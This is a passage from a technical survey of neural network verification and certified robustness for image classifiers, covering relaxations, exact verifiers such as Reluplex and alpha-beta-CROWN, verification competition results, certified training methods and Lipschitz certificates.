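Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest changes PGD found that caused misclassification. On MNIST, PGD's changes were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times as large for those trained on the bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset, and they overstate the looseness of the bounds if PGD missed smaller changes that also cause misclassification.

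### Relaxations beyond the barrier

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by using the separate inputs of a neuron and not just the range of their sum. In the example, x1 is at most 1, so h1 is at most 1 + x2 and h2 is at most 1 − x2. These limits add up to exactly 2, which certifies the input with c = 2.5.

This method works well on the example because x1 and x2 can vary independently. In later layers, the inputs are neurons that depend on the same pixels, so the bounds become loose again. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on these limits still did better than any method restricted by the barrier could.

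Maleki and colleagues instead keep the triangles and add a few of the products that the semidefinite bound uses. In each hidden layer, they choose at most 32 pairs of values that seem likely to affect the margin. For each pair, they introduce variables p for the product and q and r for the two squares, then require p² ≤ qr. This second-order cone constraint takes much less computation than a condition on the full matrix. In the example, with every product included, the method limits h1 + h2 to 2√2, or about 2.83, which is better than the linear limit of 3 but not enough for c = 2.5.

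On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they found:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | not given |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 minutes |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 minutes |

Accuracy under PGD attack was 90.00%. The second-order method was about a thousand times faster than the semidefinite one, but it failed to certify many robust images. Its advantage over linear bounds is uncertain, because Maleki and Adibi had certified 42% with linear bounds on a network they described the same way.

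On a small CIFAR-10 network, the new method raised certified accuracy to 41.02%, from 2.00% with linear bounds. The perturbation budget was only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step.

Maleki and colleagues also compared their method with α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching, or splitting unstable neurons into separate cases. On networks trained for certification, the two methods' certified accuracies differed by at most 2.7 percentage points (eight of the 300 test images), and the new method's was usually higher. Both methods averaged about 40 seconds per image on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the new method averaged 305 seconds and α,β-CROWN averaged 120.

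These results do not show that the second-order method is tighter in general, because α,β-CROWN was limited to two minutes per property and a graphics card with 12 GiB of memory. With enough time and memory, branching can close the remaining gap. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two MNIST networks tested at a larger budget than the one used in training. The second-order method finished on both, but certified only 8.00% and 7.33% of the images, while 32.00% and 34.33% were still correctly classified under PGD. The largest network in this comparison had about 417,000 parameters, while Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network had roughly 365 million.

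SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, adds constraints from the semidefinite approach to CROWN's backward calculation. According to Maleki and Adibi, it gives much tighter bounds than CROWN and can still handle deep networks.

### Running cheap verifiers first

All of these verifiers are sound, so an image needs a certificate from only one of them. Maleki and Adibi use this to save time by running a fast verifier on every image and a slower one only on those left uncertified. If the fast verifier takes time T1 and certifies a share p of the images, and the slow one takes T2, the average time per image is

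$$T_1 + (1-p)\,T_2$$

Maleki and Adibi combined linear and semidefinite bounds on two MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. On a network trained on a linear bound, the linear verifier certified 82% of the images, and the average time fell from 329 minutes to 59. On a network trained with a semidefinite method, the linear verifier certified only 42%, and the time fell to 191 minutes. The combination certified as many images as the semidefinite verifier alone on both networks. The reported times are so close to 329 minutes multiplied by the share of images the linear verifier failed to certify that Maleki and Adibi probably calculated them from averages rather than timing the combined runs. The real saving would be smaller if the images left for the semidefinite verifier took longer than average.

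Combining verifiers can also certify more images. At a budget of 0.25, linear bounds certified 14% of the images for the second network, the semidefinite bound 22%, and the combination 36%. The two verifiers must therefore have certified entirely different images. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite bound, although tighter, missed images that the linear bounds certified because its solver often failed to reach a solution.

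Maleki and colleagues refined the idea by treating each wrong class separately. With ten classes, certifying an image takes nine proofs, and a fast verifier may provide most of them. Their version tries linear, second-order and semidefinite bounds in turn for each wrong class, and stops work on the image as soon as all three fail for one class. On the network with 500 hidden neurons, this reduced the average time per image from 329 minutes to 71. Leaving out constraints that rarely improved the semidefinite bound reduced it further to 45 minutes, with certified accuracy still at 86.15%. At that rate, the 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 313 days on one computer.

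## Exact verification

Given enough time, an exact, or complete, verifier can determine for every image whether an allowed perturbation changes the network's classification. This is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. For any fixed choice of which neurons are active, the network is a single linear function.

### Splitting into cases

A ReLU with input s and output h is either active, with s ≥ 0 and h = s, or inactive, with s ≤ 0 and h = 0. Each state is a set of linear constraints. A verifier can add the network's weighted sums, the limits on each pixel, and the condition that the margin is zero or below. Once it fixes the state of every neuron, checking whether an adversarial example exists is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. If no combination of states has a solution, the image is robust.

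In the two-neuron example there are four cases:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 + h2 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2x1 | 2 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |

With c = 2.5, the margin is therefore at least 0.5, which is its true minimum. Linear bounds gave −0.5, so they could not certify this input.

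The drawback is that the number of cases doubles with each unstable neuron, so 30 unstable neurons give more than a billion cases. Practical methods try to settle most of them without examining each one.

### Reluplex and the difficulty of the problem

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. There are 45 of these networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, so checking every combination of states would mean up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, and splits neurons only when it has to:

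1. Treat s and h as separate variables for every neuron, and find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the rule h = max(0, s).
2. If some neuron breaks the rule, change s or h to repair it, then restore the linear constraints.
3. If the same neuron keeps breaking the rule, split it into its active and inactive cases.
4. Stop when the values satisfy everything, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has led to a contradiction, which gives a proof.

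Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm can find one or rule one out in reasonable time on every large network. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For this clause, the neuron

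$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q)$$

returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The outputs for all clauses therefore add up to zero exactly when every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 would allow cheating, but two more neurons per variable can compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Finding an input that makes both totals zero solves the logic problem.

One hidden layer is enough for this, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify. But the result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. One test set in the 2025 verification competition consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that three of the seven tools solved all 100.

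### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole problem in a form that commercial optimisation software accepts. For each unstable neuron, whose input s ranges from l to u, they added a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge s, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le s - l\,(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

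With a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = s. With a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. Stable neurons don't need the variable a, so tightening l and u with a fast method before the search can make the problem much smaller.

If a can take any value between 0 and 1, these conditions describe the triangle relaxation. The software starts from this relaxation, which limits h1 + h2 to at most 3 in the example. It then tries a = 0 and a = 1 for one neuron after another until the limit falls to 2.

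Tjeng and colleagues applied the method to networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For an MNIST network trained for certification, they determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. 4.38% of the images did, so robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. Salman and colleagues used this type of encoding to obtain the exact results in their comparison of relaxations.

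### Branch and bound with linear bounds

General optimisation software becomes slow on large networks. Most leading verifiers now combine case splitting with linear bounds, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases at once. This is branch and bound:

1. Search for an adversarial example with an attack such as PGD, and stop if one turns up.
2. Compute a linear lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the image is robust.
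3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into its active and inactive cases.
4. Compute a new bound for each case, discard the cases with a positive bound, and split the others again.

In the example with c = 2.5, suppose the verifier splits the first neuron. In the inactive case h1 is zero, and the upper line for h2 gives

$$h_1+h_2 \ \le\ \frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1 \ \le\ 2$$

When the first neuron is inactive, the margin is at least 0.5, so this case needs no further work. When it is active, h1 equals x1 + x2 and the limit is still 3. Splitting the second neuron lowers the limit to 2 in both of the resulting cases. The verifier has therefore proved robustness with three final cases instead of four. In a large network, settling one case early can spare the verifier from checking billions of others.

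The number of splits the verifier needs depends on which neurons it splits. One method computes a quick bound for each possible split and chooses the split with the tightest bound. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) attributes this method to Bunel and colleagues. For networks with few inputs, a verifier can divide the range of an input instead of splitting a neuron.

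α,β-CROWN adds two improvements to the basic method. The α part adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to raise the bound. The β part makes use of the condition that each split imposes. Suppose A·x + d is a linear lower bound on the margin, and the verifier is working on the case s(x) ≥ 0 for a neuron in the first layer. For any β ≥ 0,

$$\min_{x:\ s(x)\ge 0} m(x)\ \ge\ \min_{x}\ \left(A\cdot x + d - \beta\, s(x)\right)$$

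where the minimum on the right covers all allowed images. The inequality holds because β·s(x) is never negative when s(x) ≥ 0, so subtracting it cannot raise the bound above the true minimum. With β = 0, the verifier ignores the condition. Gradient ascent looks for a better value, and the bound remains valid even if the search stops early.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also adds constraints that rule out some impossible combinations of neuron states, and uses the mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks.

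### Judging attacks and defences

When an attack needs larger changes to fool a defended network, either the nearest adversarial examples are further from the original inputs or the attack has become worse at finding them. Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, distinguished between these explanations by computing the smallest change that would fool a small MNIST network with about 20,000 weights.

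One method starts with an adversarial example found by the Carlini and Wagner attack, then uses the verifier Reluplex to check whether another exists at a smaller distance. Repeating this check at different distances locates the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists, to any desired precision.

The attack's examples were on average about a tenth further away in ℓ∞ distance than the true minimum. The gap was similar on a network trained with the multi-step PGD method of Mądry and colleagues, so this training had not simply made examples harder for the attack to find. The training increased the true minimum distance by a factor of 4.2. This is stronger evidence than any attack could provide, but it comes from ten images and a very small network, and some searches ran out of time.

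On larger networks, an exact verifier with a time limit can still narrow the range of possible robust accuracies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six networks trained for certification. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The last column of the table gives the range of possible robust accuracies, from the certified accuracy to that figure plus the share of timeouts.

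| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |
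| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4–32.4% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the usual budget, robust accuracy is known to within about 1.3 percentage points for both the standard and the wide network. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks used about 35 days of computing time without settling any images.

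### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many properties concern image robustness, while others come from fields such as aviation and power systems.

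The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and nine extended ones. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for an undecided case, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guesses are right more than about 94% of the time. However, the organisers usually do not know the correct answer, so a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

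On each benchmark the best tool received a score of 100 and the others a proportionate share, for a maximum of 1,600 in the regular track:

| Tool | Score | Properties reported to hold | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
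| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

Some tools can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, so it can miss counterexamples. For large networks, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV and nnenum swapped places in a second ranking that allowed for small rounding errors in the counterexamples, while the other places stayed the same.

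The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results in 2025:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
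| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every case. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters but contain operations harder to bound than ReLUs. α,β-CROWN left 75 of their 200 cases undecided at a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

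For VGG-16, the largest network, α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties and found a counterexample to the other. Some of these properties allow changes to all the colour values and others to only a single pixel, so the result does not show that exact verification works for VGG-16 at the usual budgets.

The percentages for TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the transformers understate how many ordinary images the tool could settle, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed those benchmarks, had removed cases that simple linear bounds could prove. Competitors can also propose benchmarks and adjust their tools to them in advance, so the results may be better than an ordinary user would get.

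Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

König tested eight exact verifiers with their default settings on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.012, or about 3/255. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, at least one of three GPU-based verifiers solved 2,364 of 2,500 cases, but only 102 of these were proofs of robustness, and the rest were adversarial examples. König also found that the best verifiers complement each other, so running several can settle more images than running the best one alone.

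The 2026 competition, which ended in Lisbon in July, had 13 tools and 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Wehbe and Bak created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then linear bounds without splitting, came ninth.

### Changes to a few pixels

An attacker with an ℓ0 budget can change only a few pixels but can give them any value. The verifier must therefore also consider every possible choice of pixels. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels.

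For a linear function of the image, the worst case is still easy to find by calculating how far each pixel alone could lower the function and adding up the five largest amounts. Linear bounds can use this calculation directly, but they are too loose at larger budgets. Verifiers therefore divide the pixel sets into groups. For example, a verifier can cover all six pairs of pixels from {1, 3, 7, 8} by checking only the three groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, because every pair lies in at least one of them.

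Earlier verifiers required each group to contain all the changed pixels, but *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) allows some to lie outside the group. One proof can then cover every attack that changes pixels 1 and 3 together with any three others. If the proof fails, the method fixes a third pixel and tries again. Once it has fixed all five pixels, it uses the mixed-integer encoding for any cases still undecided.

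With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. It took an average of 75 seconds per case on the fully connected networks and 151 seconds on the convolutional ones. The test covered 13 networks but only ten CIFAR-10 images, so the results are better evidence for handwritten digits and the similar Fashion-MNIST images than for colour photographs.

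### Reusing proofs

Verifying many groups of pixels on one image repeats much of the work. Some verifiers try to avoid this with templates. A template is a set of intervals, one for each neuron in a middle layer, for which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives the right answer. If the intervals for a new group lie inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer.

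Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, calculate when this saves time. Suppose the network has L layers that take equally long, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of the groups fit inside it. The share of the computation saved, before the time spent on building and checking templates, is

$$\rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}$$

If a network has seven layers and half of the groups fit a template at layer 2, the saving is about 36%. A template at layer 6 would save only 7%, which the extra work could easily cancel out.

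A template must also be wide enough to contain the intervals of many groups, yet narrow enough for the proof to succeed. Any neuron that is unstable for one of these groups is also unstable for the template, so if different groups make different neurons unstable, the template's bounds become too loose. Das and colleagues found that the extent of this problem varied widely between networks and training methods, and that templates sometimes made verification slower.

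FastCert tests a small sample of groups, then decides where to place templates, or whether to use any. On ℓ0 verification tasks, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using templates.

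## Training for certificates, and the gap to attacked accuracy

Adversarial training can make a network hard to attack without making it possible to certify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network against PGD on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an exact verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten test images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) ran a verifier on the first 500 images for similar networks. The verifier certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.3% and 41.6%, respectively.

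Many of the uncertified images may still be robust. These networks have so many unstable neurons that the bounds are loose and the verifier runs out of time before it has checked every case. But others may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts, at a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a change within that budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

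Certified training avoids this uncertainty by making the network easier to verify. It computes bounds during training and adjusts the weights to improve them.

### The interval-bound loss

Interval bound propagation gives every logit a lower and an upper limit. Gowal and colleagues combine these into a set of worst-case logits, with the lower limit for the correct class y and the upper limit for every other class:

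$$\hat z_j(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} l_j(\varepsilon) & \text{if } j = y \\ u_j(\varepsilon) & \text{if } j \neq y \end{cases}$$

The training loss is then

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y)$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and κ sets the balance between the two terms. The ℓ(z, y) term is the ordinary loss. The ℓ(ẑ, y) term is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. To tighten the bound, Gowal and colleagues compute limits for the differences between logits directly from the last hidden layer.

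Training on the full budget from the start would mean working with very loose bounds, so they introduce the bound gradually:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period, with ε = 0 and κ = 1.
2. Raise ε steadily to the training budget, and over the same steps lower κ to 1/2 or 0.
3. Keep both values fixed for the rest of training.

On CIFAR-10, the warm-up took 5,000 of the 100,000 training steps and the gradual change took 50,000. On MNIST, they took 2,000 and 10,000 of 60,000. Gowal and colleagues found that the gradual increase in ε was necessary. They also got better results on MNIST by training at a larger ε than they tested at, such as 0.4 for a test at 0.3.

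The two-neuron example shows how training can tighten the bounds. Interval bounds limited h1 + h2 to 4, although its true maximum was 2. Suppose training subtracts 2 from the second neuron's input, so that h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 2). That neuron's input is then never positive, so h2 is always zero and interval bounds give the exact limit of 2. With c = 2.5 they certify the network's input, which even linear bounds could not do for the original network. However, the network can no longer use the information in h2.

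Real networks change in a similar way. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on interval bounds at 2/255, and only about 1% of its neurons were unstable around a test image. Gowal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 8/255. Interval bounds alone certified 31.6% of the test images for that network, and an exact solver raised this only to 32.0%.

Interval training is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for training against PGD and two minutes for training on Wong and Kolter's bound. This speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to train a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They certified 6.1% of the test images at a budget of 1/255. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 16.0%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training.

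### Why looser bounds can train better

Gowal and colleagues often got better results by training with interval bounds than with tighter ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval training reached 32.0% certified accuracy, compared with 20.8% for Wong and Kolter's tighter bound. At 2/255, both methods reached 50.0%. Part of interval training's advantage may come from network size, because the largest network Gowal and colleagues used was too big to train with Wong and Kolter's bound.

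*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations can make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN's choice of slopes shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron's input s ranges from −1 to u, and its output h adds to the margin. CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ s if u is exactly 1, which allows h to fall to −1, but it uses h ≥ 0 if u is slightly below 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound on the margin by 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds limit h to between 0 and u in both cases, so they change smoothly here.

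However, looser bounds are not always better. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear bound for the final result. In tests by Mao and colleagues, it certified more CIFAR-10 images than pure interval training at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%).

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Interval training restricts the network so strongly that accuracy suffers. Later methods relax the restriction by training partly on an attack. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes interval bounds for only a small part of the allowed region:

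1. Run PGD to find a damaging image within the budget.
2. Take a small box around that image, with radius λε for some λ between 0 and 1, and shift it if necessary to keep it inside the allowed region.
3. Compute the interval-bound loss for this box and train on it.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval-bound loss:

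$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The best weight α depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues used α = 0.01 for a budget of 2/255 and α = 0.5 for 8/255. Another method, TAPS, uses interval bounds for the earlier layers and PGD for the later ones.

The losses in these methods may lie below the true worst-case loss, so a low value proves nothing. The proof has to come from a verifier after training, and it usually has to be an exact one. Mao and colleagues compared three verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255:

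| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified with intervals | Certified with CROWN-IBP | Certified with an exact verifier | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy of the three with an exact verifier, though it would appear to have almost no robustness from interval bounds alone. Certifying it on the full test set took about 75 hours on one graphics processor, roughly twice as long as for the network trained on interval bounds.

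MTL-IBP often works best with a one-step attack. In ordinary adversarial training, such a weak attack can lead to gradient masking and inflated results. Masking cannot inflate certified accuracy, because a sound verifier's proof does not depend on an attack failing.

### What fair tuning changed

New methods had often looked better than older ones partly because researchers compared them with old published results, obtained with different verifiers and poorly tuned settings. Mao and colleagues tuned each of the main methods and used them to retrain networks of the same design, which they checked with the same verifier. They also corrected faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer using averages over a batch of images.

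Nearly every method improved, and the lead of the newer ones over interval training shrank. The table compares interval training with the best of the newer methods by certified accuracy:

| Dataset and budget | Interval training, published | Best newer method, published | Interval training, retuned | Best newer method, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 93.80% | 93.95% |
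| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 55.99% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 35.28% | 35.41% |

The newer methods still have a large lead at 2/255, but at 8/255 they lead by only 0.13 percentage points. That is smaller than the standard deviation in certified accuracy across random seeds, which was 0.2 to 0.6 points depending on the method. At 8/255 the newer methods more clearly improve accuracy on unaltered images, where MTL-IBP reached 54.3%, compared with 48.5% for interval training. All these figures may be slightly optimistic, because Mao and colleagues appear to have tuned the settings on the same images they certified.

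The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could not be certified for any of six networks, each trained with a different method. If the networks' failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 766. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are inherently harder to certify. The choice of exact verifier made little difference, as two leading ones disagreed on only nine images at this budget.

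### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use distillation to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses. Both start with an adversarially trained teacher, which is accurate but hard to certify, and train a student of the same design to imitate it while also training on interval bounds.

De Palma makes the student imitate the teacher's values just before the last layer. The training loss includes a penalty for the distance between the two networks' values, computed from a mixture of the student's values on an attacked image and their interval bounds. He added this penalty to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, and averaged the results over six training runs:

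| Dataset and budget | Unaltered images, without teacher | Unaltered images, with teacher | Certified, without teacher | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

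The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is well within the variation between runs. The other gains in certified accuracy are larger than that variation, but none exceeds 1.2 percentage points.

Melis and colleagues instead make the student's probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's probabilities on the original:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\right) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

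With distillation, the best difference between two logits is finite, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. If the teacher gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog", the KL term is smallest when the student's logits for them differ by log 2, or about 0.69. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite optimum makes the loss smoother. Defensive distillation also used a teacher's probabilities as soft labels, but the evidence for its robustness was that attacks failed, whereas a verifier checks these students.

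Their method certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, 0.48 and 0.32 points above the figures they list for De Palma's method. On MNIST, it beat the best earlier results by one image in 10,000 at a budget of 0.1 and by three at 0.3. SortNet, which limits the network's Lipschitz constant by design and does not use ReLUs, is still clearly ahead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39%.

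Melis and colleagues also ran De Palma's method at 2/255 and certified 59.80%, compared with 65.20% for their own method in the same test. De Palma had reported an average of 64.43%. The rerun used a different teacher and settings chosen for Melis's method, so much of the 5.4-point difference between the two methods probably comes from the set-up.

### Separating the two gaps

Certified accuracy can be lower than the attacked accuracy of an adversarially trained network for two reasons. The verifier may fail to prove robustness that exists (a proof gap), and certified training may produce a less robust network (a training gap).

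The table separates them using the results of Mao and colleagues. For each budget, it shows the network with the highest certified accuracy beside the adversarially trained network of the same design with the highest attacked accuracy. Adversarial training used PGD for MNIST at 0.1 and EDAC, a refinement of PGD training, for the other budgets.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Certified training: unaltered images | Certified training: certified accuracy | Certified training: attacked accuracy | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Adversarial training: attacked accuracy |
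|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (TAPS) | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.58% | 99.47% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (TAPS) | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% | 99.51% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 89.18% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (MTL-IBP) | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 78.95% | 42.48% |

The proof gap is at most the difference between certified and attacked accuracy for the same network. On CIFAR-10, that difference is 3.3 percentage points at 2/255 and 0.6 at 8/255, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy of these networks by at most those amounts.

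The training gap is the difference between the two attacked accuracies, which is 4.7 points at 2/255 and 6.5 at 8/255. It is less certain than the proof gap, because no verifier can show how robust the adversarially trained networks are, and a better attack might lower their attacked accuracy. It also depends on which adversarially trained network is used for comparison. A network trained with plain PGD at 8/255 had an attacked accuracy of only 35.9%, slightly less than the certified network. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is much larger, at 10.4 points for 2/255 and 24.7 for 8/255. On MNIST, all these differences are below one percentage point.

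Reducing one gap can widen the other. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight α of the interval-bound loss on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose on both unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the network became too hard to verify. With adversarial training alone, the proof gap is almost as large as the attacked accuracy.

The gap is wider still when the adversarially trained network is larger and has more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about twice the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in these tests. It was far larger than those networks and also trained on synthetic images, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

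## Lipschitz certificates and the CLEVER score

A Lipschitz certificate needs only one number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Once this number is known, certifying an image takes about as much computation as classifying it. Interval bounds, linear bounds and exact verifiers, by contrast, bound the network's neurons separately for each image.

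### The certificate

A network whose logits form the vector z(x) has Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm if L is the smallest number for which

$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2 \ \le\ L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

holds for every image x and every change δ. The margin falls fastest when the correct logit drops and the runner-up's rises by the same amount a. It then falls by 2a while the vector of logits moves a distance of √2·a, so the margin can fall by at most √2 times the distance the logits move:

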